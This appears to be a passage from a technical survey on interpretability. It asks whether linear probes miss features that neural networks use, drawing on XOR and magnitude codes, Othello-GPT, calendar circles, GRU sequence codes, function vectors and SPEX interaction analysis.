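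The theorem applies to features that Saurez and colleagues call communicable. Such a feature must occur in more than one context, and a fixed linear readout must recover its value in every context. The readout could be a weighted sum of the token scores. Since the scores are weighted sums of the activations h, the readout has the form w·h for some fixed vector w. Any change to h at right angles to w leaves the result unchanged, so the readout uses only information along the direction of w, which is the same in every context.

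The proof is short because the definition assumes most of the conclusion. If a fixed weighted sum recovers a feature everywhere, a linear probe with the same weights will recover it too. The dispute is over whether the features a network relies on meet this definition, and the theorem does not show that they do.

The paper also addresses why features might be linear. A language model has far more tokens than activations in each vector, so the tokens cannot all have directions at right angles to one another. Saurez and colleagues argue that it is most efficient to build each token's direction from a smaller set of shared features, such as "is a country", each with its own direction. This argument also assumes a linear readout, and that only a few features are active at a time.

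In their own experiment, they replaced the usual linear readout of a two-layer transformer with a small nonlinear network and trained the model to divide one number by another modulo 97. Knowing only one of the two numbers is almost no help in predicting the answer. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations, without letting it affect the transformer. In one run, the nonlinear network reached about 95% accuracy on held-out examples and the linear probe only about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%, so some information about the answer was linearly readable, but far less than the nonlinear network used.

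In some runs with other random starting weights, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, as did the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. The linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. So a nonlinear last layer allows representations that linear probes cannot decode, but does not guarantee them.

Most language models have a linear last layer, but nonlinear steps separate it from the earlier layers. A weighted sum at the start of a step need not equal the feature that the step computes. In the XOR network, for example, a linear probe can read s before the ReLU but can read XOR only after it. The readout argument therefore guarantees a feature's visibility only where a weighted sum equals that feature. One step earlier, the feature may not be visible even if the network already holds all the information needed to compute it.

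### Magnitude coding

The sum s in the XOR network is an example of magnitude coding. Its distance from zero determines the label, and its sign is irrelevant. A network can use the same number for a second feature by giving the sign a meaning too. Suppose an activation takes one of four values:

| Mentions food? | Mentions a country? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | +3 |
| yes | yes | +1 |
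| no | yes | −1 |
| no | no | −3 |

A linear probe can detect whether a text mentions food from the sign of the activation. It cannot detect whether the text mentions a country, because the average activation is zero either way. Mentioning a country lowers the activation by 2 in texts that mention food and raises it by 2 in texts that don't, so the effects cancel in the full data, as they do for XOR. An inspector could recover the country feature by squaring the activation or by examining texts with and without food separately.

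BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, based its competition *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* on a small text classifier that stores a feature in much this way. A pretrained encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers. A five-layer ReLU network then predicts eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the text mentions a food, names a person or asks a question. BlueDot told entrants that seven of the features were linear after a particular layer, and asked them to find and explain the one that was not.

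The exception was whether the text mentioned a country. For each feature, one entrant trained a linear and a nonlinear probe on that layer's 64 activations. The linear probe's AUC for country was 0.487, about the same as guessing, while the nonlinear probe's was 0.987. Both probes scored at least 0.995 for every other feature.

The entrant then found that the layer stored country along nearly the same direction as food. Texts that mentioned a country were close to zero along this direction, and the rest were further out on either side. The squared position along the food direction predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. The two features were unrelated in the data, with the 1,500 texts divided almost equally among the four combinations of food and country. The entrant also checked whether country was an XOR, AND or OR of two other labels. None of the 63 combinations matched it more than 51.2%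 of the time.

Another entrant described the code as a distance from the centre of a plane, with the angle encoding food and sentiment. The entrant tested whether the network relied on this distance by changing the activations. Moving texts without a country towards the centre changed the country prediction in 82% of cases, and moving texts with a country outwards changed it in 99%. At most 1.2% of predictions for the other features changed. The network therefore used the information that the nonlinear probe detected.

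Linear probes on the neighbouring layers would have revealed the feature. In a third entrant's tests, a linear probe for country was 99% accurate one layer earlier, 43% accurate at the chosen layer and 96% accurate one layer later. The second entrant traced the drop to the ReLU. Just before it, a linear copy of the feature existed mainly in 53 neurons whose values were negative for almost every text. The ReLU set those values to zero and left only the distance code. This is the opposite of its effect in the XOR network, where a ReLU makes the feature linearly readable.

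BlueDot's description suggests that it created this encoding on purpose. BlueDot writes on the puzzle's page, "Most neural networks represent features linearly in their activations. Ours doesn't." It also asks entrants to train a model with an "even weirder" representation. But the page does not explain how BlueDot trained the original. One entrant described the training as ordinary, while another suspected that BlueDot had trained the network to defeat linear probes at that layer. The classifier proves that a working network can rely on a feature that a linear probe misses. Because BlueDot probably arranged this, it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has the same result.

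### The cost of linear decoding

Ordinary training might favour nonlinear codes if they let a network store more features in the same number of neurons. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), calculate how many extra neurons linear decoding requires. They distinguish two properties that researchers often treat as one. A layer represents features linearly if each active feature adds its own vector to the activations. The features are linearly accessible if a weighted sum of the activations can also recover each feature's value.

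The first property does not guarantee the second when there are more features than neurons. Their vectors must then overlap, so a weighted sum that reads one feature also picks up a little of the others. With 10,000 neurons and random directions, the typical overlap is about 0.01. If 100 other features are active and all their overlaps have the same sign, their combined effect is about 1, as large as the feature itself. Because few features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can reduce this interference by searching for a small set of features that together explain the whole pattern of activations.

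Here, m is the number of features, k is the largest number active at once, and d is the number of neurons. The next table gives the growth rates from Garg and colleagues' abstract, with examples for a million features. The examples use natural logarithms and omit constant factors, so they are meaningful only relative to each other.

| Decoding | Neurons d | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, enough | k·log(m/k) | 115 | 921 |
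| Linear, at least | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Linear, enough | k²·log m | 1,382 | 138,155 |

Linear decoding thus needs at least about k/log k times as many neurons, which is 4 times as many when ten features are active and 22 times as many when a hundred are. If few features are active at once, the gap is small, and the number of features a layer can hold under linear decoding grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

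This result has limited implications for real networks. The factor k² comes from requiring the decoder to work even for the worst combinations of active features. In the example with 10,000 neurons, overlaps with random signs would mostly cancel and leave interference of about 0.1, which would rarely cause a probe to make an error. The best nonlinear decoders also carry out a long search, whereas the next layer of a network has only one nonlinear step. Garg and colleagues extend their results to decoders that add a bias and an activation function to the weighted sum, which suggests that decoding each feature with a single ordinary neuron would not save space. The theorem shows that nonlinear codes can save space, but it does not show that gradient descent finds them.

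### Features with little variance

A high-order feature can be linearly readable and still easy to overlook. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on 32 input bits to output both the value of one bit (the easy answer) and the parity of four others (the hard answer). The remaining 27 bits were irrelevant. By the end of training, the network gave both answers with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

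The researchers then used linear regression to predict every activation in the last hidden layer from each feature's value, and measured the share of the total variance that each feature explained. Averaged over ten training runs, the easy feature explained far more than the parity. A plot of the two directions in which the activations varied most showed two clusters, divided entirely by the easy feature. The parity made almost no visible difference in the plot and appeared only in directions with less variance. Someone who saw only the plot would conclude that the network did something very simple.

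A linear probe can still find a low-variance feature because it is trained to predict a specified label. But noise obscures a weak feature more easily. Suppose the easy feature shifts the activations by 3 in either direction along one axis, and the parity shifts them by 0.5 in either direction along another. The parity then explains less than 3% of the variance due to the two features. If each axis also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a linear probe has an AUC of almost exactly 1 for the easy feature and 0.92 for the parity.

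The order in which the network learned the features accounts for part of the difference. The easy feature was readable with at least 98% accuracy before training, and the network learned to report it almost at once. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the parity was improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the parity first and added the easy feature later, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

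Another part of the gap arises because a network can compute a parity in many ways. A network might represent particular combinations of the four bits strongly and their parity only weakly. To check this, the researchers measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations together. The easy feature still dominated when the network learned both tasks at once. When it learned the parity first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the combinations explained slightly more variance than the easy feature.

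Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in image and language networks, though some architectures, training methods and tasks weakened or reversed them. In the parity experiment, the network needed each feature for exactly one of its two answers, so the difference in variance did not reflect a difference in importance. Someone who inspects only the highest-variance directions will therefore tend to find the simple features a network learned early and miss high-order features that matter just as much to its output.

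## Do language models use features that linear probes miss?

Language models may use features that linear probes miss, but clear cases are rare. The best-documented example comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat short sequences. In transformers, several features that looked nonlinear became linearly readable once researchers changed the labels or gave the probe a second output. Linear probes have also found combinations of features that a language model has no obvious reason to compute.

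The dispute is usually about the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, separate a weak version, that networks encode some concepts this way, from a strong version, that they encode all concepts this way. The weak version has ample support. The linear readout argument supports the strong version only where a weighted sum reads the feature directly. In a convincing counterexample to the strong version, a linear probe must miss the feature, and changing the feature must change the network's output.

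### The Othello board

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained for *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It receives a list of moves in the board game Othello, such as "D3, E3", and predicts which moves are legal next. Its input never includes the board. To test whether it tracked the board anyway, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify the square as black, white or empty.

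Nonlinear probes got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.2% in a network with random weights. A probe that identified the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would get about 27% wrong, because just over half the squares are occupied on average over a full game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that linear probes performed close to random, so the board looked like a feature that only a nonlinear probe could read.

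A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the problem was the labels. The players take turns, and the legal moves depend on which pieces belong to the player about to move. When they relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", linear probes could recover the board state. The next table shows how the two labellings relate.

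| Player to move | Piece on the square | Black to move (+1) or white (−1) | Piece is black (+1) or white (−1) | Piece is mine (+1) or yours (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| black | white | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| white | black | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| white | white | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In every row, the last column is the product of the two before it. The piece's colour is likewise the product of "mine or yours" and whose turn it is. The network represented "mine or yours" directly, so the first probes were being trained to predict an XOR. Neither labelling is high-order in itself. Which one looks like an XOR depends on which variables the network represents directly, and an inspector usually doesn't know that beforehand.

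An inspector with only the black-or-white labels could still have found the board by training one linear probe on positions where black moves next and another on positions where white does. Within each group, colour and ownership differ at most by a sign. A very small network is enough to produce the linear representation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for ownership succeeds even on an Othello-GPT with one layer.

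Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could control Othello-GPT's predicted moves by adding vectors to its activations, which is good evidence that the model relies on an internal board. Linear probes miss that board only when they use the wrong labels.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, returned to the same model. Linear probes for the board use 192 separate directions, one for each square and state, and reach 99% accuracy. Nothing in them reflects the fact that two squares are neighbours, or that "mine" means the same on both. Lee and colleagues therefore built a probe from shared parts. In one version, each square s has a vector r of 52 numbers, each state c has a vector f of two numbers, and the probe turns the model's 512 activations into a 52-by-2 matrix B. The score for state c on square s is

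Σᵢⱼ rᵢ Bᵢⱼ fⱼ.

This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. The two-dimensional vectors for the states separated empty squares from occupied ones along one axis and "mine" from "yours" along the other.

The score multiplies three learned quantities, but the activations enter only once, through B, so for any given square and state the score is a weighted sum of activations. When Lee and colleagues represented each square with 64 numbers, the directions implied by their probe matched those of separately trained linear probes almost perfectly. They found structure that the linear features share, which a list of separate directions does not show, but they found no feature that linear probes had missed.

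Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model relies on its internal board by changing pieces on that board and checking whether the predicted moves fitted the new position. On 1,000 test positions, the number of errors fell nearly to zero with both kinds of probe, even when several pieces changed at once. They tried a range of strengths for the change on every position, so the result shows that a suitable change exists but doesn't show that a single strength works for every position.

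### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for language model features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. They then grouped similar directions and examined each group. In GPT-2, an early language model, they found three groups, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, with the items in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, a later open model, they found circles for days and months.

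Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. Having a circle therefore does not mean that a model can do calendar arithmetic with it.

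In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved a day's or month's representation to another point on the circle and set the rest of that layer's activations for the word to their average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing all the layer's activations for that word. In Mistral, they also moved the point inside and outside the circle, and its angle largely determined which day the model gave. This is strong evidence that both models rely on the circles.

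Linear probes can find these circular features. Engels and colleagues located each circle by fitting a linear map from the activations to two coordinates, and they call the features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace. A yes-or-no linear probe can also identify a single day of the week, because a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six.

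A linear probe could not read some properties of a month from the circle, such as whether its number is odd. Odd- and even-numbered months alternate around the circle, so being odd has no correlation with either coordinate in that plane. A model that needed this information would have to compute it from the circle with a nonlinear step or store it elsewhere.

Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 for signs of an irreducible two-dimensional feature, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They found few other groups they could interpret. They could not say whether multidimensional features are rare, have more than two dimensions or escaped their method.

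### Sequences stored by size

Csordás and colleagues found a feature that linear probes miss. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one symbol at a time and keep a running summary in a fixed-size vector. Each network read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order, so the vector at the end of the input had to hold the whole sequence.

The smallest networks stored the symbols at different magnitudes, much as the number 5.38 stores the digits 5, 3 and 8. The first digit is easy to read, but reading the 8 requires subtracting the 5 and then the 0.3. In the GRUs, each symbol had its own direction regardless of its position, and later symbols were stored as smaller multiples of their directions. At each step, the network produced the symbol with the largest multiple, received it as the next input and subtracted it, so that the next symbol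 then had the largest multiple.

A weighted sum of the summary vector's entries mixes all positions together, so no fixed direction isolates the third symbol. Csordás and colleagues trained probes to read the whole sequence at once from networks with 64 activations. The linear probe and an ordinary neural-network probe both failed, but a probe designed to remove one symbol at a time was about 98% accurate.

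They then tested what the network relied on by changing the summary in ways intended to encode a different sequence. The first method swapped the linear subspace assigned to each symbol, and the second swapped the one assigned to each pair of neighbouring symbols. The third learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. To change a symbol, it added the difference between two symbols' vectors, multiplied by the scale for that position. The table shows how often the network then produced exactly the intended sequence.

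| Method | 48 activations | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled difference | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

For the two smallest network sizes, only the scaled difference worked. When the researchers removed most of its dependence on position, its accuracy fell to 21%. The networks themselves repeated 95 to 97% of sequences correctly, so the method accounts for most of their behaviour.

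In the last row, the scaled difference also worked on the largest networks, although these kept each symbol in its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the method was flexible enough to imitate the linear code. A successful intervention therefore does not prove that a network uses the code the intervention was designed for. For the small networks, the failure of the linear methods is as important as the success of the scaled difference.

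These networks developed their nonlinear code while learning a simple task, whereas the designers of BlueDot's puzzle probably arranged the one in its text classifier. This is the best evidence that ordinary training can produce a feature that a network relies on but that both linear and standard nonlinear probes miss. But the code appeared under specific conditions. Nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations, far more than 64 activations can keep in separate directions. Larger networks did not need the code and stored the sequence linearly, as did GRUs of the same small size that did not receive their own outputs as inputs. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models may face similar pressure, since such models have many more features than activations, but the researchers did not test any transformers.

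### Function vectors

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for hidden information in six versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with seven to nine billion parameters. A function vector is a model's average activations on prompts with worked examples of a task, minus its average activations on prompts without them. Adding this vector to the activations on a new prompt makes the model more likely to perform the task. Nadaf used 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter.

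For each of the 72 model-task pairs, Nadaf used three tools to check whether the correct answer was readable from the activations at any layer, without adding the vector.

The logit lens takes the activations of an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for each token. It requires no training. The logit lens counted as successful if the answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of examples.

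The tuned lens first corrects for differences between layers. In this study, it rescaled and shifted each activation separately to resemble those in the final layer, then applied the same final step.

The third tool was a nonlinear probe, a neural network with 1,024 hidden units trained to predict the answer. It also had to do at least five percentage points better than an identical probe trained on randomly reassigned answers.

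| Simplest tool that could read the answer | Pairs of model and task |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| Nonlinear probe | 5 |
| None | 5 |

Nadaf did not train an ordinary linear probe, so the table does not show that linear probes miss these ten features. The logit lens can use only the directions that the model's final step uses, and this version of the tuned lens can only rescale and shift. A linear probe could have used any direction. The largest gap was for first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, where both lenses scored 8% and the nonlinear probe scored 91%, against 35% for its control, but a linear probe might have done as well as the nonlinear one.

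The five pairs that no tool could read are also weak evidence. Three of them concern the typical colour of an object. The answers came from a set of about eight colours, so a probe that ignored its input and listed every colour could have the right one in its top ten. The control probes did this and scored 88 to 99%, so the test cannot show whether the activations contain the colour. In the three other models, the logit lens read the colour for 39 to 73% of examples.

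Another of the five pairs is finding synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where the nonlinear probe scored 5%. On past tenses in the same model, the probe scored 0% and the logit lens scored 100%. Nadaf trained the probe on some words and tested it on others, so its training data probably included few of the correct answers. The probe can miss answers that the logit lens finds, so we can infer little from its failure on synonyms. The last pair is identifying first letters in the base Llama model, where the probe scored 33% and its control scored 31%.

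There is also no evidence that the model relies on a hidden answer. Nadaf interprets function vectors as instructions, such as "name the capital", that later layers carry out. If so, the early layers need not contain the answer in any form.

The scoring may also explain part of the gap. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while a lens counted as successful only if it predicted the answer as the next token. In the base Llama model, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens predicted it at most 8% of the time at any layer of the steered runs. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token scores, so a gap there would have to come from the scoring and not from hidden information.

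The study is a good reason not to rely on the logit lens alone when monitoring a model, but it does not establish that language models use features that linear probes miss.

### Comparisons of linear and nonlinear probes

Nonlinear probes have often recovered little more than linear probes trained on the same activations. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear and nonlinear probes both recovered the spatial relation almost perfectly. They also report that adding the direction for a relation to the activations shifted the model's output towards that relation.

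This was an easy test, because the sentence states the relation. Linear probes were almost perfect, so nonlinear probes had little room to improve. In the harder test of bias probes from the first section, nonlinear probes rarely did better, but they were trained on few examples. With a small sample, a probe can miss a real nonlinear feature or appear to find one that doesn't exist.

The clearest exception is the large gain from Lee and Kondor's degree-two probe on agreement between words at different positions. Whether two words agree is a relation between them, much like XOR. A probe that can extract a property of each word and multiply the two can compute agreement itself, so its score alone does not show that the model computed agreement or needed to.

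### Linearly readable XORs

In 2024, experiments on LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, suggested that linear probes can find far more features than expected. The researcher who ran them was testing, and expected to refute, the claim that when a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even if the combination has no apparent use.

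The inputs were roughly 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing the word "not". The researcher put "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the rest. Each statement then had three yes-or-no features: whether it began with Alice, contained "not" and was true. Linear probes read the layer 14 activations at the final full stop.

A linear probe read the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" with near-perfect accuracy. This XOR is true of Alice's statements without "not" and Bob's statements with it, and knowing it should not help predict the next word. Linear probes did as well on every other XOR the researcher tried. In one variation, random text was followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and a linear probe could read whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" was present.

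As the first section explained, a linear probe can reach 75% accuracy on an XOR even if the model has no direction for it, but these probes did much better. The researcher also took the statements with "not" and those without it, and subtracted each group's average activation from that group, so that no linear probe could detect the word. Probes could still read the XORs that involved it, so the model had separate directions for them, though weak ones. "Contains not" and "begins with Alice" appeared in the first and third highest-variance directions, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

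The readable XORs depended on something the model had learned, rather than appearing by chance because a large network mixes its inputs so thoroughly. To test this, the researcher shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned but kept the same range of values. Probes on the shuffled copy could still read "begins with Alice" and "contains not", but their accuracy on the XOR of the two stayed at or below the 75% baseline.

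Comparing the model with its shuffled copy does not completely rule out chance. A second researcher passed random bits through ten layers with random weights. A linear probe could read XORs when the input contained many copies of each bit, but not when each bit appeared only once. Trained language models often hold the same information in many places, so they may produce readable XORs by chance more easily than a shuffled copy.

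Another explanation is that the model computes related features for good reasons. With features that equal 0 or 1,

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b),

so a probe that can read a, b and their AND can also read their XOR. If a is "the first name is Michael" and b is "the last name is Jordan", a model has an obvious reason to compute the AND. For Alice and "not" it doesn't, but it may have many features that correlate weakly with the combination, and a probe could add them up. The first researcher favoured this explanation without finding it fully satisfying, because near-perfect accuracy would require many such features or very little noise.

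Interference between features could also create XORs. Suppose a and b are ±1 bits, and the model represents a by the vector v + u when b is +1 and by v − u when b is −1. This could happen if the same attention heads carry both features and partly compete. The part of the activations that represents a is then

a(v + b·u) = a·v + ab·u.

The last term is the XOR, with its own direction u. The XOR is a by-product, and if u is much shorter than v, it has little variance, as in the experiments. In this account, XORs of three or more features should be even weaker.

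Finally, the model may compute some XORs because it uses them. The word "not" reverses whether a statement is true, so it makes sense to combine it with other features. Models might also compute many combinations in early layers, when it isn't yet clear which ones later layers will need. Neither idea has direct support. The experiments only measured activations, and nobody changed an XOR direction to see whether the output changed.

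The result may also not hold for other models and features. Another researcher tried a similar test on a different model, using the Alice-or-Bob prefix and whether a product review was positive. Linear probes read each feature with more than 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on the XOR, no better than the baseline. The researcher called these results preliminary. In a test on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, XOR accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one training checkpoint. These exceptions are consistent with the idea that whether probes can read an XOR depends on the model and the features, and they count against the claim that models represent every XOR.

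Readable XORs can make a probe less reliable even if the model never uses them. Suppose a probe is trained to read a from examples in which b is always −1. The XOR, ab, then always equals −a, so the probe can use the XOR direction as well as the direction for a. If the two are equally strong, it gives them equal weights with opposite signs. When b changes to +1, their contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. If the XOR is only half as strong, a simple probe would give it half the weight, and the signal for a would fall from 1.25 to 0.75 instead of to zero. The probe would still work but would tolerate less noise.

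This agrees with how the probes behaved. A probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" worked less well on statements with it. Varying only the property of interest in the training data is therefore not enough, because a feature that stays constant during training can still affect the probe later.

### Would stronger probes settle the matter?

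A more powerful probe can detect more relationships, but it needs more data, and its success is harder to interpret. A layer with 4,096 activations, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, has about 8.4 million quadratic terms, counting squares, and 11.4 billion distinct triples. A full quadratic probe trained on 10,000 examples would have more than 800 coefficients per example, so it could fit even random labels.

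Of the nonlinear probes in Nadaf's study, 591 had the right answer in their top ten for at least 95% of training examples, but 426 of those did so for fewer than 10% of test examples. Held-out data exposes this kind of overfitting as long as the test inputs are really new. Nadaf kept all eight phrasings of the question about each word together in either the training set or the test set, so the probes could not succeed on the test set by recognising a word they had already seen.

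The way the data is split can also push scores below chance, as it did for some probes on the shuffled LLaMA. If five of ten statements about India are true, and a random split puts more true than false ones in the training set, most of those left for testing are false. A probe that learns to associate India with truth will then do worse than guessing. Repeating the shuffled-copy test with 10,000 new inputs avoided these very low scores.

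Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which compare a probe with one trained on random labels, address a different problem. To build such a control, Nadaf assigned each input word a random answer from the task's own set and kept it the same across all eight phrasings. On object colours, the real probes scored 82 to 88% across the six models, but the control probes scored even higher.

A control task cannot show whether the network or the probe did the computation. A nonlinear probe can learn to compute the XOR of two bits itself and still be accurate on new inputs. On random labels it has no rule to learn, so it does no better than chance. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks would then be as large as possible, even though the network never combined the bits. Passing the control shows that the probe found a real regularity in the activations, but not that the network computed the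 feature.

Removing a feature before probing can also mislead. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) studied ten networks that predict properties of molecules. To see what the networks encode about a molecule's shape, Steier used linear regression to remove from their activations everything that linearly tracked its composition, meaning which elements it contains and in what proportions. As a check, Steier then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what remained. Gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, recovered 68 to 95% of its variance, so the linear removal had left information about composition behind.

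A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose x is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and one activation holds x³. The best linear prediction of x³ from x is 3.4x. Subtracting it leaves these values:

| x | x³ | x³ − 3.4x |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −8 | −1.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.2 |

The remainder is uncorrelated with x, so a linear probe cannot detect x. But its four values are all different, so a nonlinear probe can recover x exactly.

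Steier calls the nonlinear results misleading and recommends linear probes for activations treated this way. That is sensible if the aim is to measure what is linearly available after the removal. But linear probes would be the wrong choice for someone who removed a feature to stop a network from using it, because later layers are also nonlinear and might recover the feature much as the trees did.

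Polynomial probes are a compromise between a linear probe and an unrestricted one. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), Oldfield and colleagues trained them one degree at a time to detect harmful requests and responses in language models. The first stage is an ordinary linear probe, the second adds products of two activations, the third adds products of three, and so on. A monitor can compute the higher-order terms only for ambiguous inputs. On two large safety datasets and four models with up to 30 billion parameters, these probes matched or beat neural-network probes of the same size.

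These probes, like Lee and Kondor's, restrict which products they can use. For example, the colour of an Othello piece is the product of a linear reading of "mine or yours" and a linear reading of whose turn it is. With 512 activations, those two readings need 1,024 weights, while a full set of quadratic terms needs 131,328. The restriction works only if the hidden relationship has the assumed form. Adding degrees one at a time also helps locate the source of an improvement. If accuracy on new data rises when the probe gains products of two activations, the linear probe was missing something that such products can express, though the network may not compute those products itself.

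The difficulty remains when researchers use a nonlinear map to test reliance. To test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, they map parts of its activations to the algorithm's variables, swap those parts between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed perfectly even though they could not do the task, because the map supplied the missing computation.

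Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this but rules out codes like the one in the small GRUs. It is more useful to allow one particular nonlinear form, then test whether it could succeed even on networks that don't use that form. Csordás and colleagues, for example, used a scaled difference. It worked much less well on small networks that used a linear code, as expected if the restriction matters. But it also succeeded on the large networks, so the restriction was not always tight enough.

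## How much do language models depend on high-order interactions?

How much language models depend on high-order interactions varies with the task. When researchers hide words from a model that classifies the tone of short film reviews, single words and pairs explain more than 90% of the change in its output. Larger groups matter more when a model has to combine facts from several sentences. At least in small models, the largest high-order interactions nearly always come with lower-order ones among the same words. But hiding words only shows which words a model's output depends on, and doesn't show how the model combines their values. Experiments that vary the values have found a three-way dependence that no pair of words reveals.

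### Masked words as bits

Masking experiments measure how a model's output depends on its input, whereas the probes in the previous section look for information inside the model. A researcher takes one text and replaces some of its words with a placeholder that carries no information. Each word is treated as a bit, +1 if kept and −1 if masked, and the model's score, such as its confidence that a review is positive, is a function of those bits. The researcher masks each word independently with probability 1/2, so the Fourier expansion from the first section applies. The coefficient for a set of words measures how much the score depends on those words jointly.

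Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Suppose a model gave these scores while the other four words stayed in place:

| "never" | "fails" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | +3 |
| kept | masked | −1 |
| masked | kept | −1 |
| masked | masked | +1 |

The coefficient is 0.5 for each word and 1.5 for the pair. A method that scores each word separately would give "never" and "fails" slightly positive scores and miss the double negative.

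### How SPEX finds interactions

A text of 1,000 words contains about eight trillion sets of five words, far too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions are large and that each involves few words, and it uses masks designed to exploit this.

The method first draws eight random patterns of words and forms all 256 combinations of them to use as masks. Many different interactions are indistinguishable on these masks, so a Fourier transform of the scores sorts the interactions into 256 bins and gives only the total for each bin. If few interactions are large, most bins contain at most one large interaction.

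SPEX identifies the large interaction in a bin by rerunning the 256 masks with the same set of words switched in each one, from kept to masked or the reverse. The interaction's contribution changes sign if the switched set contains an odd number of its words, so each repetition gives one yes-or-no fact about which words are involved. The switched sets come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can still identify the interaction when smaller ones in the same bin corrupt some of the signs.

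SPEX then subtracts each interaction it finds from the other bins that contain it. This may leave another large interaction alone in its bin, so the search continues until it finds no more. With three separate groups of masks, SPEX runs the model 43,008 times for a text of 1,000 words. Kang and colleagues set the code to correct five errors. Each word in an interaction uses one correction, which limits the search to roughly order five.

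GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a question about a runaway trolley that was heading away from the people on the track. SPEX found a four-way interaction, among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", that counted against the right answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the usual version of the puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people.

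### How much each order explains

Kang and colleagues randomly masked parts of a model's input and measured how much of the resulting variance in its score a list of interactions could explain. For short inputs, they could also fit every interaction up to a chosen order. The three tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering questions that combine facts from several articles (HotpotQA), and answering questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic (DROP). The sentiment model was a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The other two tasks used a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

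| Task and input length | Order 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 68% | 90% | – | – | 93% |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% | 87% |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 29% | 53% | – | – | 58% |

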